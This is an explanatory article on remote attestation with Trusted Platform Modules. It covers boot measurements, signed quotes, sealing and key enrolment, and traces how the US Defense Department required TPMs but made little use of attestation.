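# Remote attestation with Trusted Platform Modules in government computing

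## What a TPM records and what a signed report proves

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component, either a separate chip or part of a larger one, that holds cryptographic keys and a record of the code a computer loaded as it started. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, maintains the specification, *TPM 2.0 Library*, which ISO and IEC have also published as the international standard ISO/IEC 11889. In remote attestation, one machine uses this record to give another machine signed evidence of its state, which the second machine evaluates. An organisation might ask for such evidence before it lets a laptop onto its network.

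The US Department of Defense has required TPMs in new computers since 2007. Its offices use them mostly to protect keys and encrypt disks, and seldom for attestation. Proposals to verify what AI chips are running would depend on attestation.

### Hashes, signatures and the extend rule

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, such as 256 bits for SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value, and changing one character gives a value with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a file that hashes to a chosen value. A hash can therefore identify a program without containing it. In trusted computing, a *measurement* is the hash of a piece of code or configuration, taken before the machine uses it.

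A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. The check does not show when the message was signed or whether it is true, so attestation has to establish both by other means. The signature algorithms in existing TPMs would also fail against a large quantum computer. Version 185 of the specification adds a quantum-resistant signature algorithm for the keys that sign attestations, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). The group expects the industry's full migration to take some time.

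The TPM keeps its record in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a chosen value into the registers that record start-up. It can only *extend* them, which means handing the TPM a measurement $m$ and having the TPM compute

$$\text{new value} = H(\text{old value} \parallel m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\parallel$ means writing one string after the other. Suppose a register starts at zero and the machine loads a driver with measurement $a$ and then a bootloader with measurement $b$. The register ends at $H(H(0 \parallel a) \parallel b)$. If the bootloader comes first, it ends at $H(H(0 \parallel b) \parallel a)$, which is a different number.

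In a toy version, $H$ multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, squares the result, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. Suppose the driver's measurement is $a = 5$ and the bootloader's is $b = 8$. The register goes from 0 to 25 to 58 if the driver is measured first, and from 0 to 64 to 78 if the bootloader is. The final value therefore depends on the order of the measurements as well as their contents.

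The toy rule would be useless for security, because anyone can run it backwards with a little arithmetic. Running a real hash function backwards is infeasible. Suppose the bootloader was malicious and its author wants the register to hold the value a good bootloader would have left. The TPM has no command for removing $b$, so the attacker could only extend the register again, with an input that changes its present value to the desired one. For SHA-256, finding that input would take on the order of $2^{256}$ attempts.

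Restarting the computer returns the registers to their starting values. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), which sets out how PC firmware must use a TPM, therefore forbids resetting either the TPM or the computer without the other. If the TPM could restart alone, software already in control of the computer could fill the reset registers with measurements of its choosing.

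### One machine from power-on

When a PC's processor comes out of reset, it first runs a small piece of manufacturer-supplied code called the static root of trust for measurement. No earlier code exists to measure it. The Trusted Computing Group describes it as "implicitly trusted", and the reliability of everything the machine records afterwards depends on it.

This first code measures the rest of the firmware before running it. Measuring a component means hashing it, extending the hash into a PCR, and adding an entry to the *event log*, a list kept in the computer's ordinary memory. The TPM is usually a slow chip on a slow bus, so the specification recommends that the main processor do the hashing as early as it can and send the TPM only the results. The firmware then measures its own settings, the drivers on add-in cards and the bootloader, each before use. The bootloader measures the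 operating system's kernel, then starts it. The kernel can measure applications too, if configured to.

Each kind of event has its own register. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, documentation from an open-source firmware project, gives the allocation for the firmware's part:

| PCR | What the firmware records there |
|---|---|
| 0 | Root of trust for measurement, main firmware, built-in drivers |
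| 1 | Configuration of the platform |
| 2 | Code of additional drivers and applications |
| 3 | Configuration and data for that code |
| 4 | Boot manager code and attempts to boot |
| 5 | Boot manager configuration, disk partition table |
| 6 | For the manufacturer's own use |
| 7 | Secure Boot policy |

Registers 8 to 15 belong to the operating system. According to the documentation of Dasharo, a firmware distribution, bootloaders such as GRUB2 also write to the log, so if an analyst cannot reconstruct a register's value from the firmware's events alone, the firmware is not necessarily at fault. Registers 17 to 22 are for a separate chain of measurements that a running system can start without a full restart.

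Suppose someone has replaced the bootloader on this machine. The firmware hashes the replacement and extends PCR 4 with the result before running it. Once running, the replacement can send the TPM any value as the kernel's hash and rewrite the event log, which is only data in memory, but it cannot remove its own hash from PCR 4. If it edits the log to hide that hash, replaying the log will no longer produce the value in the register, and the mismatch reveals the edit.

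An inspector uses the registers to check the log, which records details such as which driver loaded, which version it was and in what order, but is not itself protected. The registers are protected but contain no readable detail, so an inspector who had only the PCR values could compare them with expected values but could not work out what had changed.

Attestation can expose a false component only if a genuine one measures it. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document on the architecture of remote attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, explains that a TPM does not collect anything itself, so another component has to supply the data. If the first code to run on the machine is false, the TPM will store whatever that code supplies.

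### Measured boot and Secure Boot

The process described above is *measured boot*, which is easily confused with *Secure Boot*, another feature of the same firmware. Under Secure Boot, the firmware checks each piece of code for an accepted signature and refuses to run code that lacks one. Measured boot records hashes without blocking any code, so a machine with a hostile bootloader starts as usual, but the bootloader's hash is recorded in PCR 4, where it can be read later.

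The US National Security Agency's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes the TPM as an observer by design, so another party has to query it and then act. Secure Boot can act by itself, but it begins only in the second phase of the firmware's start-up, so it cannot verify the code that launched it. Some configurations skip checks to start faster. Secure Boot also gives a remote party no way to find out whether it was on.

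Using Secure Boot and TPM measurement together fills some of these gaps. If a laptop's owner switches Secure Boot off to run an unsigned kernel, the laptop still starts, but PCR 7 ends at a different value. Measurement also distinguishes between versions of a bootloader, because each has its own hash, whereas Secure Boot accepts any validly signed version that nobody has revoked, including old ones with known flaws. However, someone has to know which hashes are good. NSA notes that trust data for Secure Boot is widely available and rapidly updated, and that TPM measurements have no equivalent.

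### The parties and the quote

RFC 9334 supplies names for the parties to an attestation:

- The *attester* is the device whose state is in question. It produces the evidence.
- The *verifier* appraises the evidence against a policy and issues a result.
- The *relying party* uses the result to decide something, such as whether a network switch should admit the device.
- An *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly, for example by certifying a key inside its hardware.
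- A *reference value provider*, often the manufacturer again, supplies the known-good measurements, or *reference values*, that the verifier compares with the evidence.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A company that attests its own laptops, for example, may well be both verifier and relying party. When the roles are separate, Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two routes for the evidence. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any number of relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier without reading it and waits for the result. The passport model reduces traffic, but the result describes the machine as it was when the verifier issued it.

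TPM evidence is a *quote*, a signed statement of PCR values. The exchange runs roughly as follows, with the early steps taken from *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods*, a guide from tpm2-software, an open-source project that maintains TPM software.

1. The verifier obtains the public half of the machine's *attestation key* (AK), the TPM key that signs quotes, together with certificates that connect it to a particular TPM, and checks the certificates.
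2. The verifier generates a *nonce*, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and sends it with the name of the key and a list of the PCRs it wants.
3. Software on the attester passes the request to the TPM. The TPM hashes the selected PCR values together into a single digest, places the digest and the nonce in a small data structure, and signs the structure with the AK.
4. The attester returns the signed structure along with the event log. The log itself carries no signature.
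5. The verifier checks the signature against the public key and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The verifier *replays* the log. It starts each register at its initial value, applies the extend rule to every entry in order, hashes the resulting values together and compares the outcome with the signed digest.
7. If the digests match, the verifier appraises the individual entries against its reference values and policy and issues a result. The relying party decides what to do with it.

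The signed structure has no entries that correspond to individual log entries, although the guide's loose description of the last comparison suggests that it does. *TPM2 Quote*, a tutorial page on the command, lists what the structure contains: a marker that the TPM generated the data, the name of the signing key, the caller's data (here the nonce), clock and restart counters, the version of the TPM's firmware, the selection of PCRs, and one digest for all of the selected PCRs. The log itself is unsigned, and only the replay in step 6 connects it to the signature.

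An AK should be a restricted key, which the TPM will not use to sign outside data that carries the marker of the TPM's own statements. Without this restriction, software on the machine could invent PCR values that make the machine look trustworthy and have the TPM sign them.

The TPM also has an *endorsement key* (EK), which identifies that TPM and normally comes with a certificate from its maker. The EK cannot sign quotes, as NSA notes, so the machine needs a separate AK (which NSA calls an "identity key"). Someone also has to establish that both keys are in the same TPM.

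Birkholz and colleagues observe that the nonce proves the signing happened after the verifier chose the number, but does not date the measurements themselves. A server that started in January and answers a challenge in June signs measurements taken in January. The counters in the quote help a little, since a verifier that keeps earlier quotes can tell whether the machine has restarted in between. The machine's state can also change just after it sends the evidence. RFC 9334 allows signed timestamps, or identifiers that a central distributor sends out periodically, in place of a nonce per challenge. These reduce traffic, but they require the verifier to trust a clock or the distributor as well.

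### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

TPMs come in several forms, and the form determines which attacks are plausible. A *discrete* TPM is a separate chip on the mainboard, connected to the rest of the computer by a simple bus. A *firmware* TPM, which NSA prefers to call an integrated TPM, runs inside a larger component such as the main processor. A *virtual* TPM is software that implements the same interface, usually for a virtual machine in a cloud.

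DoD Instruction 8500.01 directs Defense Department components to buy devices with a TPM of version 1.2 or later. NSA interprets this as allowing discrete and firmware TPMs, as well as virtual TPMs that draw on the host computer's physical TPM. A purely software TPM with no link to a physical TPM or other hardware security technology does not qualify. NSA is less clear about virtual TPMs that some clouds protect with secure enclaves or security coprocessors instead of a physical TPM. In one passage it describes these as software-only solutions, which would fail, but where it states the exclusion, it limits it to implementations without any hardware security technology.

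NSA declines to say whether discrete or firmware TPMs are better. Discrete chips often have stronger certifications and resist tampering better, but their signals cross a bus that someone holding the machine can probe. Firmware TPMs largely avoid that exposure, but they may have lower certification ratings and are subject to side channels, which leak information through timing and other by-products of sharing a processor. Virtual TPMs also depend on the cloud operator, which matters for attestation particularly if the operator is the party being examined.

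### Sealing, the TPM's commonest job

Most people who rely on a TPM use *sealing* and have never sent anyone a quote. Sealing stores a secret so that the TPM releases it only when chosen PCRs hold chosen values.

Disk encryption is the standard case. BitLocker, which encrypts drives in Microsoft Windows, wraps one of the keys needed to read the drive, the volume master key, with a storage key unique to that machine's TPM. By default, the TPM releases the volume master key only if measurements of the firmware, the boot loader and BitLocker's policies match the expected values. If a thief moves the drive to another computer, that computer's TPM cannot unwrap the key. If the thief instead starts the stolen laptop from a USB stick, the other system's boot loader changes the PCRs, and the TPM does not release the key. Red Hat's Linux can do the same with its own disk encryption, and administrators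 can choose which PCRs to use.

The choice of PCRs matters in practice because a legitimate firmware update changes PCR 0 just as an attack would. An owner who sealed a key to PCR 0 then needs a recovery key or must reseal it around the update. This is largely why measurements are divided among registers. The Trusted Computing Group explains that a few registers would be enough to check the log if attestation were the only use. Sealing compares only PCR values and doesn't use the log, so it helps to group events that affect trust in similar ways in one register.

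Sealing and attestation use the same registers, so it is easy to assume that an organisation with one also has the other. In sealing, the TPM compares register values locally and either releases a secret or withholds it. This involves no verifier, nonce or signature, so nobody elsewhere learns what the machine ran. An agency could encrypt every laptop this way and still have no evidence of what any of them booted.

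The tpm2-software guide describes a hybrid approach, in which a policy lets the TPM use the attestation key only while the PCRs hold expected values. A machine in the wrong state then cannot produce a valid quote. The missing quote is a strong signal, but the verifier loses the signed evidence that would help identify what changed.

### What a valid quote shows

Suppose a quote has passed every check short of appraisal: the signature is valid, the nonce matches, and the log replays to the signed digest. On the assumption that the cryptography holds, the verifier then knows that

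- the private key matching this public key signed this structure;
- the signing took place after the verifier issued this challenge;
- the structure contains this digest for these PCRs, with these counters and this firmware version;
- the event log, replayed from the initial values, produces that digest.

None of these is yet a statement about a computer. Niemi, Sovio and Ekberg, in *Towards Interoperable Enclave Attestation*, a survey of two decades of research on attestation, argue that a relying party can safely trust an entity only if it can identify the entity unambiguously, if the entity runs free from outside interference, and if the relying party has seen it behave well or trusts someone who vouches for it. They also stress that no attestation can cover the root of trust at the bottom. The verifier can authenticate that component, which is to say check whose it is, and must then take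 its conduct on trust. For a TPM quote, the gap between a valid signature and a trustworthy machine comes down to these premises:

1. The attestation key exists only inside a genuine TPM, which uses it only on its own reports. Certificates from the maker are the usual ground for believing this.
2. That TPM belongs to the machine in question and resets only when the machine does. A chip soldered to the mainboard is a physical form of this link, and cryptography can provide a logical one.
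3. The first code to run measured honestly, and so did each later component, up to the point where the verifier stops caring.
4. Nobody changed the measurements on their way from the processor to the TPM.
5. The reference values are right, and the code behind them deserves the approval. A hash can match perfectly and belong to a program with a serious flaw.
6. What the machine loaded is still what governs it. Measurements describe code at the moment of loading, and an attacker who exploits that code an hour later leaves the boot registers as they were.
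7. The machine that produced the quote is the one at the other end of the relying party's connection. Otherwise a compromised computer could pass the challenge along to a healthy one and return its answer.

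## What governments required and how much was put to use

The US government bought TPMs for years before it had much software that could use them. Its early rules covered only buying the hardware. The uses it later required were protecting keys and disks, and as of late 2024 no department-wide rule required Defense Department offices to send a quote to a verifier.

### Buying ahead of the software, 2006 to 2008

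In 2006, Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* reported that the US Army would soon require a TPM in its computers but would not retrofit older ones. The Army's network command had approved the requirement before issuing any announcement or guidelines. In March, the Army had bought Dell and Gateway laptops with version 1.2 TPMs. Ed Velez, chief technology officer of the Army's office for enterprise information systems, said the hardware was "pre-positioned" and not yet fully integrated with software. Much of that software was to come with Windows Vista, which Microsoft had not yet released. Charles Kolodgy of the research firm IDC warned that the TPM is only hardware and needs software to make full use of it.

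Nextgov also reported that the Defense Department was already considering Trusted Network Connect, a Trusted Computing Group architecture in which a network evaluates a computer before admitting it. If the computer had a TPM, the network could use attestation to detect a rootkit, which is malicious software that hides at a low level of the machine and sends false reports to antivirus programs.

The Department of Defense issued its department-wide rule after government and industry lost a series of laptops holding personal information. *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices*, a memorandum issued in response on 3 July 2007, ordered the department's components (the military services and defence agencies) to encrypt all unclassified data on mobile devices and removable media, unless the department had approved the data for public release. Its fourth paragraph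 required components to ensure that new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld devices included a TPM of version 1.2 or higher where the technology was available, in "anticipation of emerging encryption product capabilities" and of requirements for device authentication. An office that bought a computer without a TPM when one was available had to justify this in writing to the official who approved its systems.

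An attachment to the memo defines the TPM as a microcontroller that stores keys, passwords and digital certificates. The definition leaves out measurement, PCRs and attestation, so an official who learned about the chip from this memo would have thought it only stored credentials.

The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) explains why a memo about encryption required TPMs. Officials expected many future software products to use the chip's security features, and many of the department's components wanted to use them later to protect stored data. The requirement was also easy to meet, since some of the services already required TPMs and most new computers came with one.

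At first, though, offices could do little with the TPM. BitLocker had not yet been validated under FIPS 140-2, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, so the department told offices not to use it on mobile devices until it had. Components were to buy from a list of approved encryption products instead. The government had just signed ten purchase agreements, potentially worth more than $79 million, covering nine of these products. The press release attached to the memo does not mention TPMs. Components also had to report their progress on encryption against milestones of 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. The department's answers describe no such milestones for using TPMs.

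A master's thesis from the month before the memo, Wiese's *Preliminary Analysis of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Initialization Process* (2007), gives an idea of what that work would have involved. Wiese imagined a military convoy whose laptops form a radio network and identify one another by keys in their TPMs, and worked out what a depot would have to do to each laptop before it left. His procedure has eleven initialisation tasks, including clearing, enabling, activating and taking ownership of the TPM, followed by eight configuration tasks, including creating an attestation key, obtaining a credential for it and backing up the keys. Some of these tasks, such as formatting the disk, apply to any new laptop. The others need a highly trusted administrator to act as the TPM's owner for every machine, a role the 2007 memo did not provide for.

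### What the 2014 instruction changed

In March 2014 the Department of Defense cancelled the memo and moved the TPM rule into DoD Instruction 8500.01, *Cybersecurity* (2014). The new rule depends on the Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs), configuration guides that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes and the department's components must follow.

| | Memo of 2007 | Instruction of 2014 |
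|---|---|---|
| New computers that need a TPM | All, where the technology is available | Those for which a STIG requires one, where the technology is available |
| Purposes given | Encryption products, device authentication | Identification, authentication, encryption, measurement, device integrity |
| Condition on delivery | None given | Turned on and ready for provisioning |
| Buying without one | Written justification | Written justification |
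| Plan for using it | None | NSA to identify use cases, implementation standards and plans |

The 2014 rule covers fewer machines than the 2007 rule, because it requires no TPM in a computer that no relevant STIG covers. According to NSA, however, many procurement departments bought TPMs even where the STIGs did not require them. The 2014 rule also added measurement and device integrity, the purposes attestation serves, to the list of purposes for the TPM. Its condition on delivery removed an obstacle, since enabling and activating the chip are separate tasks in Wiese's depot procedure.

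In 2007 the US Department of Defense bought TPMs in anticipation of encryption products, and in 2014 it was still buying them "in anticipation of emerging trusted platform module (TPM) product capabilities". It also kept version 1.2 as the minimum in 2014. An administrative revision in 2019 did not change that, although the Trusted Computing Group had released version 2.0 in 2014. NSA now recommends buying version 2.0 or later.

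Elsewhere in the instruction, the department sets a policy that the security posture of every device should be "sensed, correlated, and made visible" to mission owners and network operators. This nearly describes attestation, but the TPM paragraph does not tell components to use the chip for it, and an office can gather such information with scanning software that relies on the computer's own report of its state.

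### What the configuration guides make people use

The STIGs go beyond purchase. NSA describes two uses that they require.

The first protects user credentials. When a computer joins a centrally managed system, such as a Windows Active Directory domain, it must guard the stored credentials with keys that the TPM protects, so that a thief who copies the credentials cannot use them elsewhere. Windows does this with Credential Guard, and Red Hat Linux does it with the kernel's key retention service. Binding these keys to PCR values is optional.

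The second is the protection of stored data, which is required on many devices. Disk encryption with a TPM satisfies the requirement, but NSA confirms that an organisation may also meet it without a TPM, for example with self-encrypting drives.

An office can therefore meet every mandatory requirement without ever looking at a measurement. Even if it seals its keys to PCR values, this produces no evidence for anyone else.

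In November 2024 NSA answered a question about whether buying TPMs without using them satisfies the instruction. It said that the department only requires organisations to buy devices with TPMs where the applicable STIGs call for them. The STIGs' own requirements still apply, so a domain-joined Windows computer needs Credential Guard regardless of the instruction. NSA also recommends using TPMs to identify devices for asset management, to check on delivery that a machine matches what the vendor shipped, and to watch the boot measurements for unexpected changes.

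These are recommendations because NSA believes some uses "may unacceptably impact device availability for some missions". The department's priorities give this reason some weight. In its instruction, the first item of the policy on operational resilience is that information and services be available to authorised users whenever the mission requires them.

A hypothetical example shows how attestation checks could reduce availability. Suppose a base has 20,000 laptops and its network refuses any that fail attestation. If one healthy laptop in a thousand fails on a given day, 20 people cannot work until someone helps them, which a help desk can handle. Now suppose a manufacturer's firmware update reaches 3,000 laptops before anyone has added the new measurements to the approved list. The next morning the network refuses all 3,000 because they were kept up to date, which locks out as many people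 as 150 ordinary days of failures.

This is a good argument against blocking machines automatically, but a weaker one against collecting evidence, because a verifier that only records quotes and alerts an analyst cannot keep anyone off the network. NSA recommends roughly this milder practice for boot measurements, which it judges well suited to monitoring because they should change seldom and at predictable times. The department could have required the collection of quotes without requiring anyone to act on them. That would still have cost money for servers, key management and staff, and NSA did not separate that cost from the risk to missions in its answer.

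The 2014 instruction assigned NSA to identify uses, and NSA published its catalogue of them more than ten years later. In NSA's announcement, Zachary Blum, one of its platform security analysts, said the document "defines use cases that have long been undefined". NSA expects more of these uses to become requirements as the technology matures. The instruction was still in place a year later, when the *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) from CSIAC, one of the department's information centres, listed it.

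### The High Assurance Platform

NSA's High Assurance Platform, a programme of the late 2000s, made attestation part of its design from the start. It aimed to produce a workstation from commercial parts on which one person could handle material of different classifications in separate virtual machines. The TPM would hold measurements of the software that kept those virtual machines apart, and a network could check them before admitting the workstation. This was attractive to an intelligence agency because secret material can leak into a less protected network if the separating software has been altered or replaced, and a signed record of the software that started would help detect the change.

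NSA's 2024 account of the field does not mention the programme. Seventeen years after the department began requiring TPMs, NSA wrote that several products supported parts of the process, such as creating TPM identities or auditing PCRs, but that no finished product combined these functions with data on which measurements to trust. The closest it named was a different project of its own, Host Integrity at Runtime and Startup (HIRS), an open-source proof of concept. HIRS could combine a device's identity, quotes and measurements into a report for a remote appraiser. It could not load vendors' known-good measurements automatically or decide by itself whether to admit the device.

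### Other governments

Some governments outside the United States worried more about who would control the TPM than about whether anyone used it. In a 2012 paper on trusted computing and Secure Boot, the German federal government said that device owners should have full control over these functions and decide freely whether to turn them on. If a foreign operating system supplier decides which software counts as trustworthy, and a ministry cannot switch the mechanism off, that company influences what the ministry's computers may run. Germany therefore preferred that owners opt in, whereas the American instruction of 2014 calls for the TPM to be on when the computer arrives.

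China developed its own standard, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which uses Chinese cryptographic algorithms, and it restricted imports of foreign encryption products. Computer makers responded by selling some models there without a TPM. TPM 2.0 made it easier to support Chinese algorithms because, as *A Comprehensive Survey of TPM for Defense Systems* (2024) explains, makers can add or remove algorithms without changing the specification. The Chinese companies Huawei, Lenovo and Nationz Technologies now have vendor numbers from the Trusted Computing Group. Even with its preferred algorithms, however, a state that distrusts foreign chip makers would have to accept the maker's certificate as proof that a foreign TPM is genuine.

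British guidance on configuring Windows devices has treated the TPM mainly as a support for BitLocker, used together with a PIN. According to the survey, European data protection law requires secure processing of personal data but does not mandate a TPM. The survey adds that the United States has rules for particular sectors but no universal requirement, and that its standards institute, NIST, has no standard devoted to the TPM.

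The survey also shows what defence advocates of TPMs tend to want from them. Its leading example is the American RQ-170 drone, which Iran claimed in 2011 to have captured and reverse-engineered. The survey suggests that a TPM could have deterred this by encrypting the drone's data and preventing tampering. Both functions protect a device in someone else's possession, and neither needs a remote verifier.

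### How many TPMs were in use

The best-known figure for TPM use, 1 to 2 percent, dates from 2011. Stephen Sprague, chief executive of Wave Systems, which sold TPM software and consulting, told the security news site Dark Reading that the industry consensus put actual use no higher than that. The article restated this as "99 percent by some estimates" for the chips left off. It also acknowledged that there was no real way to count how many TPMs were turned on, so the consensus was not based on a count. Sprague had a commercial reason to stress how much of his customers' hardware went unused, but his estimate could still be right.

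Other figures from the time are no firmer. eWeek's *Trusted Computing Fortifies Cyber-Defenses* (2011), a report from an NSA conference on trusted computing, cites Wave's chief scientist for a figure of more than 500 million computers with a TPM. Combined with Wave's other figure, this implies 5 to 10 million TPMs in use worldwide. The showcase customer was the accounting firm PwC, which used TPMs to authenticate its staff. Dark Reading put its rollout at 30,000 of 150,000 users and eWeek put it at 85,000 seats. The two may describe different stages of the project, but in 2011 it would have been hard to find out how many TPMs even one well-publicised firm was using.

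The percentage also combines cases that should be counted separately. A TPM can be present in a machine, protect keys or a disk, or sign quotes for a verifier that reads them. A TPM that is switched on may not be protecting anything or signing quotes.

TPMs are now nearly standard equipment. Windows 11 requires version 2.0, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of TPM for Defense Systems*, and NSA reports that version 2.0 TPMs are common on desktops, laptops, tablets and servers throughout the Defense Department and on most enterprise networks.

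The 2011 guess is badly out of date for the protection of keys and disks. Windows uses the TPM for BitLocker and for its sign-in feature, Windows Hello, and the STIGs require it for credentials on domain-joined computers. NSA describes the TPM as widely used to strengthen disk encryption but gives no percentage. Even perfect compliance with the STIGs would not show how many disks depend on a TPM, because authorising officials can approve exceptions and a self-encrypting drive can satisfy the data requirement.

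None of the figures above measures attestation. PwC's project authenticated users, and the 1 to 2 percent covered use of any kind, so attestation in 2011 can only have been part of that share. Products for attestation exist today, such as Microsoft's Device Health Attestation, which reports a Windows device's state before the device reaches an organisation's resources, and some organisations attest large fleets. NSA's 2024 document does not give the number of Defense Department machines that attest. Its account of missing products and uncompleted pilots is good evidence that attestation was uncommon there, but it is consistent with either 1 percent or 10 percent of machines attesting.

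The department could ask each component how many of its machines have an attestation key on record, how many returned a valid quote in the past month, and how many times someone acted on a failed quote. Components already report security metrics on a scorecard under the 2019 revision of the instruction. The third count is the most likely to reveal neglect, since a component could do well on the first two even if nobody read its verifier's alarms.

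### Explanations for the low use

Sprague's explanation was that customers did not know they had TPMs. He told Dark Reading that in 90 percent of first meetings, his company had to tell the customer's security and procurement staff that their computers already contained one. This is a salesman's recollection, but it is specific and easy to believe of private firms in 2011. It fits the Defense Department less well, since the department had been ordering the chip by name for four years. Blum's remark about undefined use cases suggests that offices knew they had TPMs but had no instructions for using them.

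Adrian Lane, an analyst at the research firm Securosis, objected that dedicated hardware costs more and takes more management than running employees' desktops on central servers. By contrast, PwC's Gautam Muralidharan said, according to eWeek, that USB tokens would have cost three times as much as the TPM to deploy and manage, and smartcards twice as much, partly because 95 percent of corporate laptops already had the chip. His comparison covers authentication, where the alternative is a separate device for each employee. With attestation, the chip is already paid for, and the expense lies in enrolling keys, running verifiers and investigating failures. Wiese's depot procedure gives some idea of the enrolment cost, but neither Lane nor Muralidharan was estimating the other costs in 2011.

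Critics also found the technology rigid. Lane called hardware inflexible and quick to age. John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner thought businesses were moving towards devices and applications that users chose for themselves, which made a technology built around "user lockdown" outdated. His prediction was reasonable for companies whose staff brought their own phones to work, but it applies less to a defence ministry, which chooses its computers and restricts what its staff can install on them. TPMs also spread to nearly all new PCs despite this trend, mostly because Microsoft came to require them. The rigidity that matters for attestation is that a routine update makes a healthy machine look wrong, as in the firmware example.

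Pescatore raised the fear of lockdown on behalf of users, and the German government raised it on behalf of owners. The fear mostly doesn't apply to an agency attesting its own laptops, because the agency owns the machines, runs the verifier and writes the policy. It becomes serious when an outsider runs the verifier, because an owner might then lose access to a service, or to its own data, if a company or a foreign government disapproved of its software. The German paper is good evidence that governments take this risk seriously, but it does not explain why the Pentagon made so little use of attestation on its own networks.

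The shortage of supporting services explains more of the American record. According to NSA, a network that admits or refuses devices on TPM evidence has to recognise each TPM's identity, evaluate its quotes, check the measurements against known good values (which few vendors publish) and move the device to the right part of the network. In 2024 NSA found that this combination was not yet commercially available. The network also needs a quarantine area where a rejected machine can get a repaired system, a capability NSA also judged immature.

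Comparing the uses supports this explanation. The same department bought the same chips for the same staff, and the uses that became compulsory were those a single computer can perform with the operating system's own software. Attestation needs a second party with a server, a database and a policy. If ignorance of the chip or dislike of hardware had been the main obstacle, disk encryption with TPMs should have stalled too.

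The comparison has a weakness, because the uses that spread were also the ones somebody mandated. DISA required protected credentials, and Microsoft built its own features around the chip. Nobody with comparable power over buyers required attestation. A vendor deciding whether to build a complete system, or to publish measurements for every firmware release, could see that its largest potential customer had promised only to recommend one. NSA is waiting for the products to mature before it turns recommendations into requirements, and the vendors may be waiting for the requirements. NSA advises device owners to start asking vendors for the measurements, and to write requests for inventories of software components, with their hashes, into purchase and support contracts. Such terms would use the department's buying power to press vendors for the missing data, which its rules on buying the chips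 have not done.

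## Giving each machine a key that others can trust

A signature on a quote is useful only if the verifier has good reason to believe that the signing key is inside a particular machine's TPM. New computers come with an endorsement key (EK), which cannot sign quotes, and NSA wrote in late 2024 that TPMs did not yet ship with an attestation key (AK), which can. Whoever deploys the machine has to create an AK and tie it to the EK. Organisations have to do this, which is called enrolment, for every machine and again whenever the keys change.

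### The EK and its certificate

The TPM's maker usually creates the EK during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. According to tpm2-software, the certificate contains the public half of the key, the maker's name, and the TPM's model and version. The maker's certificate authority (CA), a service that confirms who holds a public key, signs the certificate. A verifier that trusts the maker's *root certificate*, which contains the CA's public key, can recognise a genuine TPM that it has never seen before.

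The EK is normally a decryption key. Some TPMs also support EKs that sign, but the standards require only the decrypting kind, according to a tutorial mirrored on broken-by-design.fr. An AK can sign, but at first no one has certified it. A laptop's owner could generate a key pair in ordinary software and present the public half as an AK. If a CA certified that key, he could sign any PCR values he liked.

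### Credential activation, message by message

Google's *Credential Activation*, documentation for an attestation library, describes the exchange as a way to prove remotely that a specific AK resides on the same TPM as a specific EK. An agency's server could use it when enrolling a laptop, for example. The exchange uses the AK's *name*, a hash of the key's public half and its attributes (the settings that fix what the TPM may do with the key).

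1. The laptop's software has the TPM create an AK, and the TPM keeps the private half. The software sends the server the EK certificate and the AK's public half. After checking the certificate, the server knows that some genuine TPM holds this EK. It does not know whether the sender has that TPM, since anyone can copy a certificate, or whether the AK is in a TPM at all.
2. The server computes the AK's name from the public half and picks a random secret. It encrypts the secret, bound to that name, so that only the EK can decrypt it, and sends the result. Only the server knows the secret at this point. The laptop's software holds a package it cannot open.
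3. The software passes the package to the TPM and indicates which two keys to use. The TPM opens the package with the EK and checks that the server made it for the name of the AK in question. The TPM gives the secret to the software only if the name matches.
4. The software returns the secret. The server compares it with its own copy. If they agree, the server knows that the TPM with this EK also holds the key with this name.
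5. The server signs a certificate for the AK, or records the key in a database, and verifiers can then accept quotes signed with it.

The proof works because a TPM releases the secret only if it holds both the EK that can decrypt the package and the AK named in it. If an attacker generates an AK in software and sends it with the EK certificate of his own genuine TPM, that TPM can decrypt the package but does not release the secret, because it has no key of that name. If he instead sends a certificate copied from somebody else's laptop, he has no TPM that can decrypt the package. He also cannot send the public half of one key with the name of another, because the server computes the name itself.

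The server must also read the AK's attributes, so it needs the full public half of the key. Arch Linux's *tpm2_makecredential(1)*, the manual page for the command that prepares the package, notes that the process works even if the server knows only the AK's name. However, the name alone does not show what kind of key it belongs to. The server should check that the TPM generated the key, that the key cannot leave the TPM and that it can sign only the TPM's own statements.

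A successful exchange does not show which computer contains the TPM. An attacker could enrol a genuine TPM in his own machine, so the buyer needs separate evidence that the TPM is in the machine it ordered.

### Why one key does not do both jobs

Using two separate keys protects privacy. An EK identifies one TPM for as long as the chip works, so if it signed every quote, any two services could compare records and learn that they had dealt with the same machine. tpm2-software (2020) gives the example of an observer who learns from a device's attestations that its owner signs in with facial recognition and uses the device at certain times of day.

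With separate keys, a machine can show different AKs to different services. A *privacy certificate authority* (CA) sees the EK, runs credential activation, and issues an AK certificate that does not mention the EK, so the services see only the AK. According to Intel, whose Trust Authority service certifies AKs, one TPM can hold several AKs endorsed by different CAs. The weakness is that the privacy CA knows which AKs belong to which TPM, so users have to trust it not to share its records.

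*Direct anonymous attestation* removes the need for that trust. An issuer checks the TPM once and gives it a credential. The TPM can then sign in a way that proves it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, even to the issuer. The anonymity makes it harder to exclude a single bad machine. Another option in the tpm2-software guide is to put the same private key in every machine, so that a signature doesn't reveal which machine made it. But if that key leaks from one machine, the operator has to revoke it and give every machine a new one.

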